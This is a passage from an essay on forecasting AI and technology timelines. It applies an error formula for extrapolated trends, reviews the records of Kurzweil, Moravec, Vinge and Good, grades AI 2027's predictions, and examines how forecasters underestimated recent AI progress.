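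Hanson's argument is a reason to think an explosion of human intelligence is less likely, but it doesn't rule out large gains. Childbirth and food supply limited how human brains could evolve, and modern medicine and agriculture have relaxed both limits. Repeated selection would also produce new combinations of genes each round, so the gains wouldn't shrink as they do when parents choose from a single batch of embryos. We don't know how soon the easy gains would run out, because hardly anyone has started pursuing them.

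A stronger reply from those who expect augmentation soon is that AI could do the biological research. If AI did a century of research in a few years, today's doubling times for neurons and maps would be useless as forecasts. AI has already sped up brain mapping on a small scale. The latest AI systems make at least ten times fewer of the most important tracing errors, and Zanichelli and colleagues say that checking a map now costs about as much as taking the pictures. They estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on brain emulation, so AIs working as researchers could multiply the workforce very quickly.

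But AI can't speed up every step equally. Suppose an enhancement implant takes ten years to develop, three for design and analysis and seven for surgery, trials and approval. If AI did the design and analysis instantly, the device would still take seven years. With such AI in 2028, the first generation would arrive in 2035 and the second in 2042. The link Kurzweil predicts for the 2030s would then have to work almost on the first attempt. Regulators could allow shorter trials, and good simulations of the body could replace some of them, but the simulations would first need data from living people.

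Emulation has the most to gain from AI, because the work of slicing and scanning a preserved brain can be split across as many machines as the budget allows. Embryo selection has the least to gain, because the children still take years to grow up. Implants fall in between. If augmentation by any of these routes can arrive by 2045 only with help from AI that outperforms human scientists, machines will have passed unaided people first. The curves now give little support to Vinge's view that augmenting humans might be easier than building superhuman machines.

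## State the uncertainty and check the record

Kurzweil gives single years, 2029 and 2045, and most of the arithmetic behind forecasts of this kind also produces a single year. Unlike a single year, a range shows whether a miss of two years would surprise the forecaster, or only a miss of twenty. A forecaster can estimate how wide to make the range by checking how far similar forecasts have missed.

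### From a date to a range

The complexity scientists Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, made this check on the costs of 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, DNA sequencing and Japanese beer. They treated progress as a random walk with a trend:

y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t).

Here y is the natural logarithm of the cost in year t, μ (mu) is the trend, which is negative when the cost is falling, and n is a random shock. Each shock changes the cost permanently, much as in Roodman's model of the world economy. Forecasters who draw a straight line through the data assume that each year's error disappears by the next year, so their ranges are too narrow.

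For a random walk, the variance of the forecast error grows roughly as

variance = K² × (τ + τ²/m).

K is the standard deviation of the yearly shocks, τ (tau) is the number of years ahead, and m is the number of past yearly changes used to estimate the trend. The first term comes from adding up τ future shocks, each with a variance of K². The second comes from error in the estimated trend, which is an average of m noisy changes and so has a variance of K²/m. Extending the trend for τ years multiplies that error by τ and its variance by τ².

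With 20 years of data and a forecast 20 years ahead, the bracket is 20 + 400/20, or 40. The standard error is K times the square root of 40, or about 6.3K, and each source contributes half the variance. The full formula also multiplies the variance by (m − 1)/(m − 3) because the forecaster has to estimate K too, which raises the standard error to about 6.7K.

The cost of transistors, for example, fell by 0.50 a year on the logarithmic scale, which halves it about every 17 months, and K was 0.24. Twenty years ahead, the standard error is 6.3 × 0.24, or 1.5, which is a factor of 4.6 in cost. At 0.50 a year, an error of 1.5 moves the date when the cost reaches a given level by three years. The table repeats the calculation for other horizons, leaving out the small correction for estimating K.

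| Years ahead (τ) | Years of data (m) | Standard error in cost | Standard error in the date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | factor of 1.8 | 1.2 years |
| 10 | 20 | factor of 2.5 | 1.9 years |
| 20 | 20 | factor of 4.6 | 3.0 years |
| 20 | 5 | factor of 11 | 4.8 years |
| 40 | 20 | factor of 14 | 5.3 years |

A 95 per cent range is about twice as wide on each side, so a 20-year forecast from 20 years of data should have a margin of six years either way.

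The error is this small because transistors improve so fast. The price of aluminium fell by only about 2 per cent a year, with yearly shocks of 8 per cent, so the same formula gives a standard error of 25 years in the date, which makes the forecast nearly useless. Across the 53 technologies, those that improve faster also have larger shocks, but the shocks increase a little less than the rate of improvement does.

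Farmer and Lafond tested the formula by forecasting from each past date and comparing the results with what followed. They fitted each trend to only five yearly changes, which gave them 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead. Once they divided each error by the size the formula predicted, errors from very different technologies and horizons had nearly the same distribution. The fit improved further when they let part of each year's deviation from the trend carry over into the next. If half of it carries over, the standard error in the example with τ = m = 20 rises by about a third.

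The test looks easier than real forecasting for two reasons. It covers only costs, and it leaves out 13 of the 66 technologies in the original collection because they had shown no significant improvement. One of them is nuclear electricity, which got more expensive, and a forecaster in 1960 would not have known to leave it out.

Using a different kind of curve does little to reduce forecast error. Wright's law, for example, ties cost to the total number of units ever produced instead of to time. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared forecasts from Wright's law with those from a simple time trend and found that Wright's law did only slightly better. The two methods usually erred in the same direction and by similar amounts, so agreement between them is weaker evidence for a forecast than it seems.

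The formula can also give a range for Kurzweil's later threshold. With a doubling time of 16 months, $1,000 would buy 10^26 calculations per second in 2076. If computing has shocks typical of a technology improving that fast, and the trend is estimated from the 84 years of his graph, the standard error is about seven years. The 95 per cent range is then about 2061 to 2091, and 2045 is far outside it. The true range should be wider, because this forecast extends well past the 20 years over which Farmer and Lafond tested the formula.

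### What the formula leaves out

Scatter around a trend is the easiest error to calculate and often the least important. Calculating it means assuming that the forecaster has chosen the right measure and threshold, and that whatever drove the trend will continue to drive it.

Uncertainty about the threshold is simple to add to the forecast's error. Suppose a forecaster thinks the threshold could easily be ten times too high or too low, and treats that as one standard error. Something improving as fast as transistors takes 4.6 years to improve tenfold, so the threshold contributes a standard error of 4.6 years. Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so 3.0 years from scatter and 4.6 years from the threshold give a total of 5.5 years. Twenty more years of price data would barely reduce this total, because most of the error comes from not knowing what a mind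 requires.

A forecaster can't include the risk of a wrong measure in the calculation in the same way, because nobody knows how far calculations per dollar, or hours of programming, might diverge from what the forecaster cares about. The best they can do is repeat the forecast with another measure and see how much the date changes.

A break in the trend does the most damage to a forecast. Farmer and Lafond found that the breaks in their data were not large or common enough to ruin the forecasts. But breaks did ruin Stine's date for near-infinite speed and von Foerster's for infinite population. In mathematics, the break was towards faster progress, when AI solved in months what would have taken decades on the old trend. If a forecaster sees a one in five chance that the trend will break before the threshold, a range that would otherwise hold 95 per cent of the probability holds only about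 76 per cent. The rest is spread over much earlier dates, much later dates, and the possibility that the threshold is never reached.

### What happened to the famous dates

The record of dated forecasts is short, and some of the dates haven't arrived. The table covers the forecasters with the most influence on this field.

| Forecaster | Claim | Date | Outcome by December 2026 | Step that failed |
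|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | People will more likely than not build an ultraintelligent machine | By the end of the 20th century | Nobody built one | No curve at all; he misjudged how hard the problem was |
| Moravec, 1988 | A $10 million supercomputer will have the power of a human brain, which he put at 10^13 operations per second | Before 2010 | The hardware came by 2003, human-level AI did not | Threshold: he counted the computing to run a mind, not to train one |
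| Vinge, 1993 | Superhuman intelligence | Within 30 years; surprised if before 2005 or after 2030 | Missed the 30 years; the wider window is still open | None yet for the window |
| Kurzweil, since 1999 | A machine passes the Turing test | By 2029 | Open, and looking likely | None yet |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | The Singularity | 2045 | Open, but hardware is far behind the pace it needs | Shape: he expected the growth rate itself to keep rising |

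Good's failed forecast is less damning than it looks. He called an ultraintelligent machine "more probable than not", and a forecaster who says that about many events should be wrong about nearly half of them. Such a machine is also much harder to build than human-level AI.

Moravec predicted the date of the hardware correctly, and even cautiously. In 2003 Virginia Tech built a machine of the required speed from 1,100 Apple computers for about $5million. The mistake was to treat that date as the arrival of a humanlike mind, and a better record of computer prices would not have revealed it.

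In 2002 Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor staked $20,000 on whether a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029, Kurzweil's date. In a 2025 experiment by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, judges chatted for five minutes with a person and with GPT-4.5, which had instructions to act like a particular kind of person. They picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73 per cent of the time. The bet sets a harder test, because its judges interview each candidate for two hours.

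In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) considered what would follow if a computer failed the Turing test in 2029 but passed in 2033. Kapor would win their bet, but Kurzweil thought his vision would still be "essentially correct", since his critics expected the wait to last centuries. His view is reasonable, because by the figures for transistors a 27-year forecast has a standard error of nearly four years, so a four-year miss would be ordinary. But a forecaster who wants credit for a pass in 2033 should have given a range that included that year.

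### How many of Kurzweil's predictions came true

Kurzweil has also made hundreds of smaller predictions, which give a better test than two or three famous dates. *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, published in 1999, described life in 2009 and 2019. In his 2010 essay, Kurzweil counted 147 predictions for 2009 and scored 115 as entirely correct, 12 as essentially correct, 17 as partly correct and 3 as wrong. The first two categories make up the 86 per cent that his admirers still quote. *Futurist predictions* cites one such admirer, the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis, who co-founded Singularity University with him.

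The Oxford researcher Stuart Armstrong wanted graders with no stake in the answer. In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) split the same material into 172 statements and gave nine volunteers the list in random order. Each volunteer worked down the list as far as they liked, marking statements on a five-point scale from true to false. One volunteer marked all 172. Of the 531 assessments they made in total, 42 per cent were "true" or "weakly true". Weighting every volunteer equally, however many statements they marked, changed the results by only about one percentage point.

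*Assessing Kurzweil* reports that a second group, recruited through the volunteering site Youtopia, was harsher. Armstrong and colleagues gave this group less weight because its members did not work through the statements in random order. Armstrong later repeated the exercise for 2019 with 105 statements and 34 volunteers, who made 3,078 assessments.

| Graders | Year predicted | Statements | True or mostly true | False or mostly false | Couldn't say |
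|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 2009 | 147 | 86% | 14%, most of it "partly correct" | none |
| Nine volunteers | 2009 | 172 | 42% | 46% | 11% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 2009 | 172 | 30% | 57% | 13% |
| 34 volunteers | 2019 | 105 | 24% | 65% | 10% |

Allowing for late predictions explains little of the gap between Kurzweil's ratings and those of the nine volunteers. Kurzweil accepted predictions that came true a year or two late, but only 12 of his 147 needed that allowance. The volunteers also allowed for lateness, accepting anything that had come true by 2011.

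Most of the disagreement is about how to interpret the wording of the predictions. Kurzweil predicted that people would commonly wear computers embedded in clothing and jewellery. He marked this correct because people carried phones in their shirt pockets and clipped music players to their sleeves. He predicted that most portable computers would have no keyboard, and counted cameras and music players as portable computers. He also predicted that people would typically have at least a dozen networked computers on and around their bodies. To get close to a dozen, he included the printer on the desk and noted that a chip with several cores could count as several computers. These interpretations are possible, but a reader who planned a business around the predictions in 1999 would have pictured something else. Armstrong asked his volunteers to judge the predictions by how useful they would have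 been to such a reader.

The way graders divide the text also matters. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, though local roads would still be mostly conventional. One volunteer marked the first half false and the second half true, which gave him half credit. Splitting can also lower his score, because if one invention fails to appear, three further predictions about its uses fail with it. This happened with virtual reality in 2019. The five statements that every volunteer marked false included three-dimensional phone calls and a convincing artificial sense of touch.

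These percentages don't measure how good a forecaster Kurzweil is, because nobody knows what an ordinary well-informed person would have scored. Armstrong and colleagues thought 42 per cent impressive for predictions this specific, and that seems fair. They were less impressed by his grading of himself, and advised readers to trust his model of steady exponential growth over his personal judgement. The fall from 42 to 24 per cent is consistent with the error formula, in which errors grow with the horizon. The fall also has causes that no curve includes. For example, the predictions that most teaching and most meetings would be remote were false in 2019 and briefly true in 2020, when a pandemic closed schools and offices.

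### Grading AI 2027

The AI Futures Project regularly grades its own forecasts, and in much more detail. In April 2025 it published "AI 2027", a month-by-month scenario in which AI automates coding, then AI research, and reaches superintelligence by the end of 2027. It included many numbers that anyone could check later.

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) expresses each result as a pace, where 1 means that events moved as fast as in the scenario and 0.5 means half as fast. For example, the scenario predicted that the best score on the software test SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72 to 85 per cent by mid-2025. It rose to 74.5 per cent, a gain of 2.5 points instead of 13, so the pace was less than 0.2. The overall figure in February 2026 was about 0.65.

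The results varied widely between measures. OpenAI's yearly revenue reached about $20 billion against a predicted $18 billion, but its valuation reached $500 billion four months later than predicted. METR's time horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of the model the authors had meant to use, and 0.66 times the pace of the curve in their published graph, which contained an error. The overall figure also depends on how the results are averaged. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories gave a mean of 75 per cent and a median of 84, though the authors trusted those figures less.

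By July, with more data, the authors' preliminary estimate had risen to about 75 per cent of the scenario's pace. In August the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* gave a range of 70 to 90 per cent. Some of that rise may come from the choice of measures, because the August grading dropped the old benchmark predictions for mid-2025, which included the very slow SWE-bench result. The Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027 at 75 per cent of the scenario's pace, and in early 2028 at 60 per cent.

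Three months after that grading, METR's study of Anthropic surprised the same authors. Lifland and colleagues calculated that the speed-up due to AI was five months ahead of the scenario. This is compatible with the earlier finding that their forecasts had been too fast, because the two findings measure different things.

The gradings give the average pace since the scenario began, whereas the speed-up is a rate at one moment. Suppose a scenario predicts one unit of progress a month. If actual progress is 0.65 units a month for ten months and then 1.3 for the next six, the total is 14.3 units instead of 16. Progress is still behind schedule, even though it is now 30 per cent faster than predicted. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) reports that METR found this kind of change at Anthropic, whose models went from gaining about 15 points a year to about 29.

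The authors had also lowered their expectations. In February they put the speed-up of AI research among the measures furthest behind. Hardly anyone had measured it, so they were mostly revising their own estimate for early 2025, which they now thought was too high. By August, even Kokotajlo gave only a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. The November result was surprising compared with these revised forecasts, but much less so compared with the original scenario. It also came from unreleased models inside one company, which the public measures used in the gradings could not have picked up.

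This shows the risk of using a track record as a correction factor. A forecaster who multiplied the scenario's pace by 0.65 in February was assuming that the gap would stay constant, and was therefore also extrapolating, from less than a year of data.

### Forecasters who expected too little

Most people who forecast AI in the 2020s underestimated its progress, whereas AI 2027 overestimated it. In 2021 the Berkeley researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned professional forecasters to predict AI scores a year ahead. They expected the best score on MATH, a set of competition problems for school students, to reach 12.7 per cent by June 2022, but it reached 50.3 per cent. On a broad test of academic knowledge they expected 57 per cent, and the result was 67.5 per cent.

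The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger tournament in 2022 with AI experts and "superforecasters", people with outstanding records at predicting world events. The superforecasters gave a 2.3 per cent chance that AI would reach a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the AI experts gave 8.6 per cent. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached it in July 2025.

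Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found the same order among forecasts for the 18 months to October 2026. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts came closer but still underestimated it. Only the leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic. Someone who assumed that whatever they promised in six months would take six to 18 months would have done well. Todd says his own forecasts from March 2025 also underestimated progress, although critics at the time accused him of falling for hype.

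The errors went in both directions. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyses a survey that asked people to predict AI results for the end of 2025. According to Lifland and Kokotajlo, respondents underestimated AI companies' combined revenue by about half but overestimated the best SWE-bench score, predicting 88 per cent against an actual 81. The respondents chose to answer a survey about AI progress, so they probably follow the subject closely, which may be why they did better than superforecasters with a general background.

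Superforecasters may have done badly because they start from how often similar things have happened and treat rapid change as unlikely. This habit makes them good at forecasting elections and wars, but it works badly for a quantity that doubles every few months, where a forecast of "about the same as last year" is nearly always wrong.

Still, these failures are weaker evidence than their number suggests. The forecasts all covered the same few years and the same technology, and nearly all of them were wrong because AI improved faster than expected. If progress had stalled in 2023, the superforecasters' predictions would have looked accurate. Sarma and colleagues list the shortage of resolved forecasts as one of the field's main weaknesses, since without them nobody can check whether events given a 20 per cent chance happen a fifth of the time. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts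 and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) is a step towards fixing that, because it repeats a question from the first survey of the institute's panel, in summer 2025.

Longer-range forecasts in surveys have also moved earlier. Sarma and colleagues cite a survey of thousands of AI researchers whose median date for machines outperforming people at every task was 2047. In a survey one year before, the median was 2060. The median for the full automation of labour moved from 2164 to 2116.

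The surveys are decent evidence that researchers' opinions have changed, but poor evidence about when human-level AI will arrive. The median moved 13 years in one year, so it had little evidence behind it. The wording of the question alone can shift the answer by ten to 15 years. The 69-year gap between the two forecast dates is also hard to defend, since employers would be unlikely to wait two generations to use machines that beat people at every task.

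### Dates within a lifetime

Critics dismiss these forecasts by saying that forecasters put the arrival of superhuman AI just before their own deaths, in time for it to save them. Kevin Kelly named this the Maes-Garreau law in 2007, after the MIT researcher Pattie Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau.

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, tested the Maes-Garreau law on 95 dated predictions made since 1950. They could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 of them. Only 12 of the 55, or 22 per cent, put human-level AI within five years before or after the forecaster's expected death. If the dates had been spread evenly over the 60 years around that death, about nine would have fallen in the same ten-year window by chance. The law fails in its strict form because 12 is hardly more than that.

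A critic who can choose which of a famous forecaster's dates to count will usually find one that fits the pattern. Good would turn 84 in the last year of his forecast, Kurzweil will turn 81 in 2029, and Vinge's window ends in the year he would have turned 86. But Kurzweil will turn 97 in 2045, and Moravec was only 61 at the end of 2009.

Armstrong and Sotala did find a different habit, which was to predict human-level AI in about 20 years. About a third of the experts, 21 out of 62, put it between 16 and 25 years after the date of their prediction. So did 13 of the 33 non-experts, and the 15 predictions that had already failed followed much the same pattern. A date about 20 years away makes the subject seem urgent, but nobody will check the prediction until late in the forecaster's career. The critics may have noticed only that such a date falls within the lifetime of nearly anyone under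 60.

These figures are limited because Armstrong himself reduced every prediction to a single year, taking the middle of any range, and treated forecasts of partial AI and of superintelligence alike. The collection also ends in 2012. But the predictions are so widely spread that finer grading would hardly make the record look better. Among predicted dates up to 2100, the standard deviation was 26 years for experts and 27 for non-experts, so expertise made no visible difference.

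Armstrong and Sotala's explanation was that forecasters can predict how long the steady application of money and work ("grind") will take, but not when "insight" will come. Their example of insight was the Riemann hypothesis, since mathematicians seldom try to guess when someone will solve such a problem. The hypothesis's proof in November 2026 supports the claim that nobody could have predicted the year, but AI's part in the proof also suggests that enough computing can turn some kinds of insight into grind.

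A forecaster's motive for choosing a date does not make the date wrong, and a forecast read from a curve is only as reliable as the curve. The latest forecasts also fit neither pattern. If someone predicts a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, readers can check the prediction within about a year instead of waiting 20 years.
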